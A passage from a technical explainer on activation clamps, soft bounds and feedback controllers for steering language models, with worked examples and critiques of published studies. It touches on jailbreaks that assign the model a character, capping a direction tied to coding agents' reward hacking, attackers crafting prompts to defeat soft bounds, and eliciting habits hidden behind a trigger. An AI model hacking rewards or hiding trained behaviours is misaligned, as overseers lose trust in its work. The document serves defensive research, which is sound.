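where α is a strength that Jana and colleagues set to 1. (They also add a tiny constant to ‖g‖² to avoid dividing by zero.) They call the limit a barrier and note that the update resembles the one by Cheng and Amo Alonso.

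Jana and colleagues call the correction adaptive because a larger shortfall leads to a larger push. This is true of every hard clamp. Suppose the threshold is −5 and two tokens have average attention scores of −5.2 and −7. Their shortfalls are 0.2 and 2, so the second token gets a correction ten times as large, but both end at −5. If α were 0.5, they would end at −5.1 and −6, and the method would be a soft bound. An α of 1.5 would move them past the threshold, to −4.9 and −4.

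The derivation treats the query as a fixed matrix times h, but LLaVA's language model first rescales each activation according to its size. If the code corrects the activation before this rescaling, the score will be close to the threshold but not exactly at it.

These are the main results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Measure | Without the floor | With the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Captions naming an absent object, most likely token chosen each time | 47.8% | 40.0% |
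| Captions naming an absent object, tokens sampled at random | 56.6% | 47.2% |
| Share of the objects present that the captions mention, most likely token chosen | 78.9% | 77.3% |
| F1 on yes-or-no questions about objects | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| Score on open-ended questions about images | 58.2 | 54.8 |

The captions improved without leaving out many more real objects, which matters because a model can avoid hallucinations by describing less. The researchers chose their settings using some of the yes-or-no questions, so the captions are the more independent test. The open-ended score also fell for the second model, Qwen-VL-Chat, from 65.5 to 62.8. That test has only 60 questions, so a difference of about three points could be noise.

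The floor was less selective than the design suggests. On 500 yes-or-no questions about objects that often appear together, it acted at an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers where it could. Jana and colleagues cite the 16% of layers where it did not act as evidence that the floor works as a switch, but it was close to an always-on correction of varying strength. They found 28 questions where at least one rival method turned a correct "yes" into "no" and theirs did not. They searched only for cases that their own method got right, so this count doesn't show how often their method made that error and a rival did not.

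Jana and colleagues found that correcting only the query reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 47.4% to 45.6%, while correcting the whole activation reduced it to 39.6%. They attribute the difference to the keys and values, which the layer computes from the activation and stores for later tokens to attend to. Correcting the activation changes these too, so any clamp on the residual stream at one token also influences the tokens that follow.

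### Addition, ablation and fixed-value clamps

The edits below all move the activation along v, but they leave it with different projections. The operator chooses the constant c.

| Edit | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by addition | h + cv | p + c |
| Ablation | h − pv | 0 |
| Fixed-value clamp | h + (c − p)v | c |
| Cap | h − max(0, p − τ)v | the smaller of p and τ |
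| Floor | h + max(0, τ − p)v | the larger of p and τ |

Applying a cap twice in a row has the same effect as applying it once, while adding a vector twice doubles the shift. The difference matters when an intervention covers several layers. Adding 4v at each of 16 layers adds 64v to the residual stream in total, whereas a cap at the same layers makes a new correction only where the projection has passed the threshold again.

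Cheng and Amo Alonso relate addition to clamping by reversing their problem. They fix the maximum length of the change and look for the change that improves the score most. The answer is a step of that full length along W, whatever the activation, which amounts to steering by addition. The best method is therefore addition when the limit applies to the size of the change, and a clamp when it applies to the projection.

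Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, analyse a fixed-value clamp under the name ClampInv. For a vector v of any length, with u as the same vector scaled to length 1, it is

h ← h + αv − (h·u)u

The last term removes the activation's existing component along v, and αv replaces it with a constant one, so tokens no longer differ along that direction. A cap removes only the differences above the threshold. For example, a cap of 4 lowers tokens with values of 5 and 7 to 4 but leaves tokens at 1 and 3 unchanged.

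Bao and colleagues trained steering vectors that make a model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They found "no essential difference" between ClampInv and addition, and recommend addition because it is simpler and needs less computation. The two methods probably gave similar results because the steering was strong. If ordinary projections run from −2 to 2, a fixed-value clamp at 50 sets every token's projection to 50, and adding 50 puts the projections between 48 and 52. The finding is little evidence about caps and floors, because they are meant to leave ordinary projections unchanged.

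"Clamp" can refer to any of these edits, so the formula identifies an edit more reliably than the name. Golden Gate Claude used a fixed-value clamp, which is the same as a band whose two limits are equal. Bao and colleagues describe an edit from an earlier concept-suppression method as clamping values along the direction to zero, but its formula, h − max(0, h·u)u, is a cap with a threshold of zero, which leaves negative projections unchanged.

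### Unscaled directions and later layers

The formulas for caps and floors give wrong results if the direction does not have length 1, and a difference in means usually doesn't. For example, d = (3, 4, 0) points the same way as v in the first example but has length 5. For h = (1, 2, 5), the dot product h·d is 11. With d in place of v, the formula for a cap of 1.5 subtracts 9.5d from h and gives (−27.5, −36, 5). The projection onto v falls from 2.2 to −45.3 instead of to 1.5.

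For a direction d of any length, the correct cap is

h ← h − (max(0, h·d − τ) / ‖d‖²) d

The threshold must also be on the scale of h·d. A limit of 1.5 on the projection becomes 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. The excess is then 3.5, and dividing it by 25 gives 0.14. Subtracting 0.14d gives (0.58, 1.44, 5), as before. Lu and colleagues' formula omits this division, so it brings the projection exactly to the threshold only when the Assistant Axis has length 1.

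Later layers can also undo a clamp. Suppose a cap lowers a token's projection onto v from 7 to 4, and the next layer adds an update whose projection is 2.5. The token's projection is now 6.5. The layer computes this update partly from the perpendicular part of the activation, which the cap doesn't change, and partly from earlier tokens. Either could carry the information that the cap removed. A second cap at the next layer would bring the projection back to 4, but nothing limits the projection after the last clamped layer.

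Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. Cheng and Amo Alonso found something similar when they switched Llama from English to Spanish. The average probability of Spanish was 0.783 when they clamped only the middle layer and 0.987 when they clamped every layer from the eighth onwards. Both findings are consistent with later layers rebuilding what a clamp removes.

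But rebuilding can't be the whole explanation, because clamping only the last layer gave a probability of just 0.400, with no later layer to undo the clamp. The next token may already be largely determined by that stage, in which case the clamped direction would have little influence on it.

### Two clamps at once

Clamps on two directions interfere with each other unless the directions are perpendicular. In the coding-agent transcripts that Meek and colleagues studied, the hacking vector a and the decline vector b had a cosine of 0.35. Suppose an operator sets a cap of 4 on the projection onto a and a floor of 3 on the projection onto b, and a token's activation has projections of 6 and 3. Moving the activation along a to meet the cap lowers its projection onto b by 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, to 2.3, which is below the floor.

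The cap subtracts 2a, which also lowers the projection onto b by 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, to 2.3. This is below the floor of 3, so the floor adds 0.7b. That raises the projection onto a by 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.25, so it ends at about 4.25, above the cap of 4.

Alternating the two clamps repeatedly would solve the problem, because each round reduces the violation to about 12% of its previous size. A single joint correction can also meet both limits exactly. Here it is about −2.28a + 0.80b, with length 2.14, compared with 2 for the cap alone. The length rises steeply as the directions become more alike. With a cosine of 0.99, meeting the same limits would take a correction of length 14, which could well do more damage than the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

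Applying two caps in sequence can change the activation more than necessary. If both projections are 6 and both caps are 4, the cap on a lowers the projection onto b to 5.3. The cap on b then subtracts 1.3b, which lowers the projection onto a to about 3.5, below its cap of 4. Both limits hold, but the result depends on which cap the code applies first. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave joint limits to future work.

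### What a clamp guarantees

A hard clamp guarantees that the projection at the clamped layer is within its limit immediately after the edit, apart from rounding errors, but it does not guarantee anything about the text the model generates. The limit on the projection holds for any prompt, including one that an attacker has designed, as long as the clamping code runs at that token.

Cheng and Amo Alonso show that a limit on the activation would also limit the text if the classifier's score at the clamped layer equalled the score of the model's final output at every point in activation space. They acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice. A classifier is trained on activations from ordinary texts, and a clamp can move an activation into a region that the training data doesn't cover.

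Their tests show that the connection can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. They trained the language classifiers on sentences from news, travel guides and books, then used the clamps on other material. Llama's average probability of Spanish stayed at 0.986 on European Parliament proceedings and fell to 0.889 on code, where the model often wrote comments in Spanish. Gemma's fell to 0.607 on the proceedings and 0.287 on code.

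Gemma often switched to another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The classifiers had learned only to separate English from Spanish, so Portuguese text may have satisfied the limit. Cheng and Amo Alonso also found that the method worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property. After an English prompt, for example, Gemma took several tokens to change language. They conclude that the clamp is better at preventing a behaviour than at reversing it.

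The text can also be wrong in a way the projection does not measure, even when the limit holds. In one caption that Jana and colleagues examined, the model correctly mentioned a computer mouse and a keyboard but put the mouse on the wrong side. The floor sets a minimum for the model's average attention to the whole image but does not control which part the model attends to.

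## Soft bounds: partial corrections and penalties

A soft bound moves a projection only part of the way back to its threshold. The edit is smaller than a hard clamp's, but the projection stays outside the threshold.

### Deriving a soft bound from a penalty

A hard clamp makes the smallest change that satisfies the limit. A soft bound replaces the limit with a penalty for crossing the threshold, so the projection may still end up past it. The derivation is standard in optimisation and does not come from a paper on steering.

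Suppose the projection p is below a floor τ, and let δ = τ − p be the gap. An edit that moves the activation a distance c along v leaves a gap of δ − c. As with the hard clamp, only movement along v helps, so the best edit is the c that minimises

½c² + (λ/2)(δ − c)²

where λ sets how heavily the remaining gap counts against the size of the edit. The derivative, c − λ(δ − c), is zero when

c = (λ / (1 + λ)) δ

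The soft floor is therefore

h ← h + (λ / (1 + λ)) max(0, τ − p) v

and a soft cap subtracts the same share of max(0, p − τ). For a projection of 2.2 and a floor of 3, λ = 1 closes half the gap and gives 2.6, while λ = 4 closes four fifths of it and gives 2.84. With λ = 99 the projection reaches 2.992. As λ grows, the result approaches the hard clamp.

The share λ/(1 + λ) corresponds to the strength α in the image-attention floor that Jana and colleagues tested, so their α of 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 1. No value of λ gives an α above 1, because overshooting the threshold makes the edit larger without reducing the penalty any further.

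The share of the gap that gets closed also depends on the length of the direction vector. If the code measures the gap with an unscaled vector of length 5, the squared gap is 25 times as large, and λ = 1 closes 25/26 of the gap, or about 96%. An operator who expected λ = 1 to close half the gap, as it does with a unit vector, would get nearly a hard clamp.

### A penalty that limits the push

A penalty proportional to the gap itself, and not to its square, gives a different rule. The quantity to minimise is

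½c² + λ max(0, δ − c)

Each small step towards the threshold now reduces the penalty by λ per unit of distance, however wide the gap is. Moving further is worthwhile until c reaches λ or the gap closes, so c is the smaller of λ and δ. The table compares the two penalties with a hard clamp when the floor is 3.

| Projection before | Hard clamp | Squared penalty, λ = 1 | Linear penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
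| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2.8 | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 2.2 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The linear penalty acts as a hard clamp on small gaps and reduces large ones by a fixed amount, λ. Because no edit exceeds λ, it suits an operator who worries most about damage from large edits. But it closes the smallest fraction of the gap for the tokens furthest outside the limit, which may be the ones that matter most.

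### Partial corrections at several layers

Unlike a hard clamp, a partial correction has a stronger effect when it is repeated across layers. Closing half the remaining gap at each of eight layers leaves (1/2)⁸, or 1/256, of the original gap if no layer adds to it. To close only half the gap over all eight layers, each layer should close about 8% of what remains.

Real layers do add to the gap. Suppose each layer lowers the projection by 0.3 before the next correction. After the first half correction the gap is 0.4. The next layer widens it to 0.7, and the second correction reduces it to 0.35. The next two corrections leave 0.325 and 0.3125, and after the eighth the gap is still about 0.30, about a hundred times what the simple calculation gives. If every layer lowers the projection by s, the gap after correction settles at s(1 − λ)/λ.

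In control theory, this leftover gap is a steady-state error, and a correction proportional to the current gap is a proportional controller. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) apply this theory by treating a model's layers as steps in time. They show that proportional correction leaves an error whenever the layers keep adding a constant disturbance. In both a randomly initialised 150-layer network and a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the error shrank over the early layers and then levelled off above zero.

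Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds an integral term and a derivative term to the proportional one. The integral term is a multiple of the sum of all the errors so far. While any error remains, the sum keeps growing and so does the push, so a constant disturbance cannot hold the activation away from its target forever. But the accumulated push can carry the activation past the target. The derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing, reduces this overshoot. In both networks, the integral term brought the error close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot smaller.

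These experiments support the argument about layers but do not test a soft bound. Nguyen and colleagues apply feedback while computing the steering vectors, and they define the error as the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. The feedback therefore responds to that average difference rather than to the gap at an individual token.

The simple calculation also assumes that the behavioural direction is the same at every layer. The Assistant Axis, for example, differs from layer to layer, so closing half the gap at one layer may not halve it at the next. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* proposes a method that approximates each layer as a linear function near the current activation, then uses these approximations to choose corrections that account for later layers. The paper also gives theoretical bounds on how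 far the activation can end up from its target.

### Gates with a fixed push

A gate decides whether to intervene and then applies a push of fixed size. Conditional Activation Steering, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, works this way. It uses a condition vector to recognise a kind of prompt and a separate behaviour vector v to change the answer:

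h ← h + f α v

Here f is 1 if the activation's similarity to the condition vector passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Once the condition is met, the method adds αv at every later step of generation.

To make the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer. They then ran a search to choose the condition's layer, its threshold, and whether the similarity had to be above or below that threshold.

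In one example, a small Qwen model was asked to name two countries that use the euro. It declined when the refusal vector was always on but answered when the vector was gated, although it wrongly gave the European Union as the first country. In both cases, it refused to write a story romanticising suicide. On the 8-billion-parameter model Hermes 2 Pro, the gated version refused 90.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones, according to *Literature Review*, a summary of the paper.

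A switch suits refusal, which is usually a decision about the whole answer. Lee and colleagues could also combine conditions, for example to refuse if a prompt contains hate speech or adult content. The drawback of a switch is that the size of the edit jumps at the threshold. Suppose a switch adds 0.8 to every projection below 3. A token at 2.8 moves to 3.6, which puts it above a token at 3.5 that the switch doesn't change. A hard clamp or a soft bound makes only a tiny edit near the threshold, so a small measurement error there has little effect.

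Gates can also work token by token. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) sets a budget for the fraction of tokens it may steer. The probability of steering a token depends on how far the current activation is from the desired direction and on a decaying sum of recent deviations. The method therefore steers more in response to a long drift than to a single deviation. A soft bound does not depend on earlier tokens, so it applies the same correction to any two tokens with the same projection.

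### Controllers that adjust the strength over time

A feedback controller also uses the past, but it changes the size of the push. Bharadwaj (2025), in *STU-PID*, used one to shorten the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out long solutions to mathematics problems. A classifier reads the average activation over a chunk of 24 tokens and estimates the probability that the chunk is redundant. The controller compares this estimate with a target of 0.3 and updates the multiple of a steering vector that it adds to the activation:

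new strength = old strength + P + I + D

The P term is proportional to the current error, the I term accumulates past errors, and the D term tracks the change in the error. The code keeps the strength between 0 and 0.40.

In the first version of the paper, Bharadwaj tested the method on 100 school-level word problems. Accuracy rose from 81% to 87%, and the average solution length fell from 1,152 tokens to 784. The drop in length is large, but a difference of six problems in 100 could easily be due to chance. Bharadwaj claims in the abstract that the method has an advantage over steering at a fixed strength, but the results table compares it only with the unsteered model. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from feedback and how much from steering itself.

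The published algorithm is also less adaptive than Bharadwaj's description, in which the controller eases off when redundancy is low. It updates the strength only when the estimate exceeds the target by more than 0.2 and otherwise keeps the last value, so the push can continue after the reasoning has improved. With a soft bound, the correction ends as soon as the projection is back within its limit.

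Two studies outside text generation compared feedback with fixed steering. *Closing the Loop* (2026) steered the pitch and note length of generated music at the same time, with 20 samples in each of five settings. Feedback damaged the music less than fixed steering in three settings and more in two. When the model composed without an opening passage, the damage score was 0.47 with feedback and 2.19 with fixed steering. In the setting least favourable to feedback, the score was 5.21 with feedback and 3.61 with fixed steering.

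*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steered models that control robots. With feedback, the robots completed an average of 71% of tasks under height steering and 72.5% under speed steering. In a test on a different robot model, a fixed push changed the steered quantity much more than feedback did but substantially reduced task success. Part of the advantage of feedback may therefore come from gentler steering and not from the feedback itself.

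### Hard and soft versions of the same floor

No published experiment appears to compare a hard clamp with a soft bound on the same direction in a text-only model. Meek and colleagues, for example, tested only hard caps and floors. The closest comparison is by Jana and colleagues, who varied the strength α of their floor on two vision-language models while keeping the threshold and layers fixed. They tested the models on their yes-or-no questions about objects that often appear together.

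| α | LLaVA accuracy | LLaVA F1 | Qwen accuracy | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 83.57 | 82.07 | 83.63 | 81.93 |
| 0.3 | 83.60 | 82.15 | 84.38 | 83.10 |
| 0.5 | 83.61 | 82.28 | 84.59 | 83.46 |
| 1 (hard clamp) | 83.67 | 83.03 | 84.80 | 83.86 |
| 1.25 | 83.00 | 82.50 | 84.73 | 83.55 |
| 1.5 | 82.40 | 81.70 | 83.80 | 81.81 |

The hard clamp did best on all four measures, and a correction that overshot by half did worse than no floor on three of them. The half correction achieved about 79% of the hard clamp's gain in F1 on Qwen, but only about 22% on LLaVA.

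On LLaVA, though, the half correction and the hard clamp differed in accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, or about two questions out of roughly 3,000. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so it can rise without accuracy improving if a model says "yes" more often. LLaVA's scores imply that the hard clamp raised the share of questions correctly answered "yes" by about 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share correctly answered "no" by about 2.2. This shift towards "yes" accounts for most of the hard clamp's F1 advantage on LLaVA.

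The design of the comparison also favours the hard clamp. Jana and colleagues chose all their settings on these same questions and didn't look for a separate threshold for each strength, though a soft bound probably needs a stricter threshold than a hard clamp. For example, a half correction with a floor of 3.8 moves a projection of 2.2 to 3, as a hard clamp with a floor of 3 would. The half correction also edits tokens with projections between 3 and 3.8, which the hard clamp would not change. Smaller edits should help most in long texts, where damage can build up, but this comparison used short answers to yes-or-no questions.

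*Thinking Leakage* (2026) gives some indirect support for gentler correction. It studies reasoning that leaks into models' answers even when step-by-step reasoning is turned off. The researchers reduced the leakage either by shifting every token's projection by the same amount or by setting every projection to one value. The constant shift removed more signs of reasoning and caused less degenerate repetition, though still more than in the original model. The researchers attribute the difference between the two edits to the variation between tokens, which the fixed value erases.

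A hard clamp erases this variation only among tokens outside the limit, so the finding may not apply to clamping. For those tokens, a half correction preserves half the difference between projections. With a floor of 3, for example, it moves projections of 1 and 2 to 2 and 2.5, and later layers can still use the remaining difference. A soft bound also does less harm than a hard clamp when the threshold is wrong, because it changes each harmless token less.

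The argument for the hard clamp is that its limit holds for every input. A soft bound with a squared penalty reduces every violation by the same proportion, so a large enough violation still leaves the projection far outside the limit. With λ = 1, an attacker who wants the projection to end up 2 below the floor needs a prompt that pushes it 4 below.

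## Choosing the threshold, the layers and the tokens

Once an operator has a direction, they must choose a threshold and the layers and tokens at which to apply it. Each choice involves a trade-off between stronger protection and fewer unnecessary edits, and the threshold affects this trade-off most directly.

### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose projections onto an assistant direction follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 during normal behaviour and 6 during unwanted behaviour, and a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The table shows the share of tokens that each of three floors would edit and the average distance it would move a token, counting unedited tokens as zero.

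| Floor | Normal tokens edited | Unwanted tokens edited | Average push, normal | Average push, unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 16% | 84% | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | 0.80 | 4.02 |

The curves overlap, so no floor separates unwanted tokens from normal ones. A floor at 6 leaves nearly all normal tokens unchanged, but it raises the average unwanted projection only from 6 to 6.8. A floor at 10 raises that average to the normal level but also edits half of all normal tokens. Many of those edits are small, though, and the average unwanted token still moves five times as far as the average normal one.

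Unwanted behaviour is usually rare, which raises the share of edits that fall on normal tokens. Suppose 1 token in 100 comes from unwanted behaviour. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, a floor of 8 would change 84 of the 100 unwanted tokens and about 1,570 of the 9,900 normal ones, so about 95% of the edits would be false alarms. With a floor of 6, 82% would still be false alarms.

### From tokens to whole responses

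A small false-alarm rate per token adds up over a long answer. If each token independently has a 2.3% chance of falling below the floor, a 100-token answer has a 90% chance of at least one edit. A 500-token answer gets 11 edits on average and is almost certain to get at least one. The rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 to keep 95% of normal 500-token answers free of edits. In the example, that means a floor of about 2.6, which would catch only about 4% of unwanted tokens.

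In practice, the projections of tokens in the same response are correlated. Lu and colleagues found that the content of a user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in where the model's next response fell on the Assistant Axis, so low projections tend to cluster in particular responses. Suppose three quarters of the variance in the normal curve comes from differences between responses and one quarter from differences between tokens in the same response. A floor at 6 still edits 2.3% of normal tokens, but only in about 29% of 500-token answers, with an average of 39 edits in each affected answer. More of the editing therefore falls on conversations that naturally sit low on the axis. In the simulated conversations of Lu and colleagues, those were mainly discussions of emotional problems and of the nature of AI, while coding stayed near the assistant end.

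### Calibrating the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues took their candidate thresholds from the projections of 912,000 responses they had generated to map characters. The sample probably includes responses for both the 275 roles and a parallel set of 240 character traits, since these would together give 906,000. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections as the floor.

Lu and colleagues found that the 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving capabilities. They looked for Pareto-optimal settings, meaning those that no other setting beats on one measure without losing on the other. They tested only four percentiles, so the best threshold could lie well away from the 25th. Their capability measure added up the changes on four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They also chose the setting with the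 same jailbreak prompts and benchmarks that they used to report its effect, before checking it on longer conversations. Choosing the best of many settings in this way tends to make the results look better than they are.

The sample size suggests that each response contributed one projection, averaged over its tokens. The floor acts on single tokens, whose projections vary much more than these averages. In the bell-curve example, suppose the averages of normal responses have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 1st percentile is then about 8.8, and a floor there would edit about 28% of normal tokens. To know how often a floor will act, an operator has to measure projections token by token.

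### Which end the percentiles count from

Lu and colleagues report that the default assistant's average response lies at about the 25th percentile of the sample. If 25% of the sample lies below that percentile, as is the usual convention, then about three quarters of the sample would be further towards the assistant end than that average response, even though most of the sample comes from models told to play a role or show a trait.

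This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. By construction, the assistant's average projection on the axis is higher than the average for fully played roles, and the assistant lies close to one extreme of the first principal component, which is a similar direction. The figures fit better if the percentiles count down from the assistant end, which would put a quarter of the sample beyond the average assistant response. That is plausible, because prompts that ask for a calm or methodical manner could push a model past its default. But the description of the calibration doesn't specify which end the percentiles start from, and a sample with enough trait responses beyond the default could also explain the figure.

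Whether percentiles are counted from the bottom or the top matters to anyone who repeats the work. If they are counted from the bottom, the 1st percentile is the mildest of the four floors and the 75th the strictest. Counting from the top reverses the order. If Lu and colleagues counted from the top, a programmer who computes the 25th percentile with a standard library will get a floor that is much too low. The programmer can check the floor by computing the default assistant's average projection at each clamped layer. A floor that matches theirs should lie close to that average under either convention.

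### A floor at a typical value

If ordinary projections spread evenly around their average, a floor at the assistant's average projection raises about half of them, as the floor at 10 does in the bell-curve example. Anthropic, however, describes activation capping as acting only when activations leave their normal range, which would leave "most behavior untouched". Lu and colleagues describe the threshold as the assistant's "typical value" and count this in its favour.

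The claim is easier to defend if it is about behaviour rather than activations. An ordinary token just below the floor moves only a short way, to a projection that is also ordinary for the assistant, and benchmark scores held up under the chosen setting. But that would mean the method preserves abilities because its frequent edits do little harm, not because it rarely acts. The share of tokens that the floor edits in everyday conversations would show how selective it is, and a hook can record this with almost no extra computation.

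A floor at a typical value also narrows the range of normal behaviour, because it removes the lower half of the variation along the axis, including any that reflects a change of tone or subject. A floor at the 1st percentile of ordinary assistant tokens would come much closer to Anthropic's description, but it would give little protection if the distributions overlap as much as those in the example.

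### Choosing the layers

Lu and colleagues tried the floor on blocks of adjacent layers, using each layer's own axis. In Qwen 3 32B, they tested blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers, moving the centre of the block two layers at a time. In Llama 3.3 70B, they tested blocks of 8, 16 and 24 layers, moving the centre four layers at a time. Blocks of 8 layers worked best in Qwen, and blocks of 16 worked best in Llama.

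| Model | Layers clamped | Share of all layers | Start of the block, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46–53 of 64 | 12.5% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56–71 of 80 | 20% | 70% |

The best depth is similar in the two models, which is some evidence that it is not specific to one of them. This depth also fits the reasons for clamping several layers, because a block this late leaves only about eight to ten layers in which the model can rebuild what the floor removed, but still acts before the next token is determined. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and a direction for another behaviour may form at a different depth.

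Every clamped layer needs its own projection threshold because activations tend to get longer in later layers. If an activation doubles in length without changing direction, a projection of 4 becomes 8, so a floor of 6 would raise the projection at the earlier layer but leave it unchanged at the later one. Thresholds on the cosine avoid this problem.

Bounding activations at more layers also adds false alarms. If a floor edits 2.3% of normal tokens at each of eight layers, the share of tokens edited at least once is 2.3% if it edits the same tokens at every layer, and 17% if the edits at each layer are independent. Projections at neighbouring layers are similar, so the true share is probably between the two.

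### A floor midway between two tails

A percentile of one broad sample does not reflect where the unwanted behaviour begins. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* instead sets its floor from two labelled samples. It tries to get a model to describe a habit it picked up in fine-tuning, such as switching to French when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Pushing activations towards the habit tends to make the model answer in French instead of describing the habit, so the researchers added a floor along a direction for coherent English. They extracted this direction from 168 pairs of responses, none of which involved French. In each pair, one response described a language, format or persona in plain English, and the other adopted it.

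To set the floor, they collected 97 responses in which a steered model answered in French and 18 in which it described the habit in English. They averaged each response's activations at each layer and computed

τ = ½ (99th percentile of the French responses + 1st percentile of the English responses)

The rule suits this case because the two samples did not overlap at any layer. For bell curves centred at 6 and 16, each with a standard deviation of 2, the two percentiles are 10.7 and 11.3. The floor is then 11, which edits 0.6% of normal tokens and misses 0.6% of unwanted ones.

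When the curves overlap, the tails cross and the midpoint loses this property. For means of 6 and 10, the midpoint gives a floor of 8, with the 16% false-alarm rate in the first table. Unequal spreads can raise that rate much further. With the same means, if the unwanted projections have a standard deviation of 3 and the normal ones 1, the midpoint is 10.3, which is above the normal mean, so the floor edits 63% of normal tokens.

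The estimate of the English tail is also rough, because the 1st percentile of 18 responses is about the lowest of them, and a nineteenth response would have about a 5% chance of falling lower. As with the Assistant Axis, tokens may overlap even when the response averages are separate.

The researchers also tried setting the floor from the 168 pairs alone, which would let a new user skip the steering runs. They trained with each set of thresholds and counted how many of 500 responses described the habit in coherent English.

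| Source of the thresholds | Described the habit in English | Answered in French |
|---|---|---|
| Steering runs, midpoint rule | 16.6% | 7 of 500 |
| The 168 pairs, midpoint rule | 4.2% | 1 of 500 |
| The 168 pairs, percentiles fitted to the first row | 29.6% | 1 of 500 |

On average, the thresholds in the second and third rows differed from those in the first by only 0.11 and 0.07 on the cosine scale, but the success rate varied sevenfold. This suggests that small errors in a threshold can greatly change the success rate. Some of the variation could be noise from training, however, because four closely spaced values of a different setting gave success rates of 1.8%, 16.6%, 8.2% and 35.2%.

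### The same floor as a penalty and as a clamp

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* uses the floor in two ways. During training it is a penalty. The loss includes 10 times the average, over eight layers, of

max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

where s is the coherent-English direction. The model's original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which learns to keep the cosine above the floor. The other use is a hard clamp on the projection while a steered model generates text, with no training.

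The researchers compared these approaches on 100 prompts, with five responses to each. A prompt counted as a success if at least one response described the French habit in English.

| Method | Successful prompts | Responses in French |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate steering at layer 22, no clamp | 8% | 0% |
| Strong steering at layer 28, no clamp | 0% | 99.8% |
| Strong steering at layer 28, clamp at layers 20–37 | 2% | 1.8% |
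| Adapter trained with the penalty, best checkpoint | 89% | 2.6% |
| Adapter trained with the penalty, step 160 | 53% | 1.4% |
| Adapter trained without the penalty, step 160 | 19% | 0% |

The steering setup that reached 8% had no clamp, so the gap between 89% and 8% doesn't compare a trained floor with a clamp. It doesn't isolate the effect of training on the floor either, because the adapter also practised disclosure on 37 prompts whose answers began by admitting to something unusual. The researchers chose the clamped setup using prompts that supplied such an opening, then tested it without one. They also picked the adapter's best checkpoint, ran the steered model on different generation software and tested only one habit.

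Two narrower comparisons are more informative. At step 160, adding the penalty raised the success rate from 19% to 53%, although this compares only one training run with the penalty and one without. With strong steering, adding the clamp cut French responses from 99.8% to 1.8% but produced successful reports on only two prompts. The clamp sets a floor on coherent English, and any coherent English can satisfy it, including a denial that the model has unusual habits.

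The researchers used the calibrated midpoint only as a starting point for choosing the clamp's threshold, even though the samples were well separated. They searched over multiples of the midpoint from 1 to 4, and nearly all the successes came at 1.5 times the midpoint.

### Which tokens to clamp

Lu and colleagues applied their floor at every token, including those in the system prompt and the user's messages. A jailbreak that assigns the model a character does so in the prompt, and the model draws on the prompt through attention as it writes the answer, so clamping activations there may weaken the character before the answer begins.

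The thresholds come from the models' answers, and projections on prompt tokens may follow a different distribution. If a user pastes in a ghost story to have it proofread, the story's tokens could lie far from the assistant end even though the task is ordinary editing. The floor would then alter the model's representation of the story it has to correct. An operator who clamps prompt tokens should at least measure false alarms on those tokens separately, and might need a lower floor.

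No direct comparison of the options is available for the Assistant Axis. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* varied the tokens on which it trained activations to align with the hidden habit. Using all tokens gave 78% of the success rate of using answer tokens alone, and using only the prompt gave 22%. This favours using the answer tokens, but the experiment pushed activations towards a behaviour during training rather than keeping them above a floor during generation.

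Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Lu and colleagues used models without reasoning training or, for Qwen, turned the reasoning mode off, so their thresholds are untested on such text, which may include rejected ideas that would never appear in an answer. Leaving the reasoning unclamped is risky for a behaviour that begins there. In the coding transcripts that Meek and colleagues studied, the decision to hack usually came late in the reasoning, so capping only the final answer would be too late.

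Clamping only the answer also takes care in a conversation of several turns. If the software keeps the keys and values from earlier turns, the clamp's effect on earlier answers persists. If it discards them and reprocesses the whole conversation, the earlier answers are part of the prompt, and the code has to locate them and clamp them again.

### Computing cost

The clamp takes very little arithmetic. In Llama 3.3 70B an activation has 8,192 numbers, so the dot product and the correction take about 33,000 operations per layer, or about 520,000 per token for 16 layers. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion, so the clamp adds about 0.0004%. Its directions and thresholds take up about 260 kilobytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the model.

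In practice, the delay depends more on the software. Each small operation on a graphics processor has a fixed start-up time, and a hook written for research can interfere with the optimisations that make a commercial service fast. Lu and colleagues list using such interventions in production as an open challenge.

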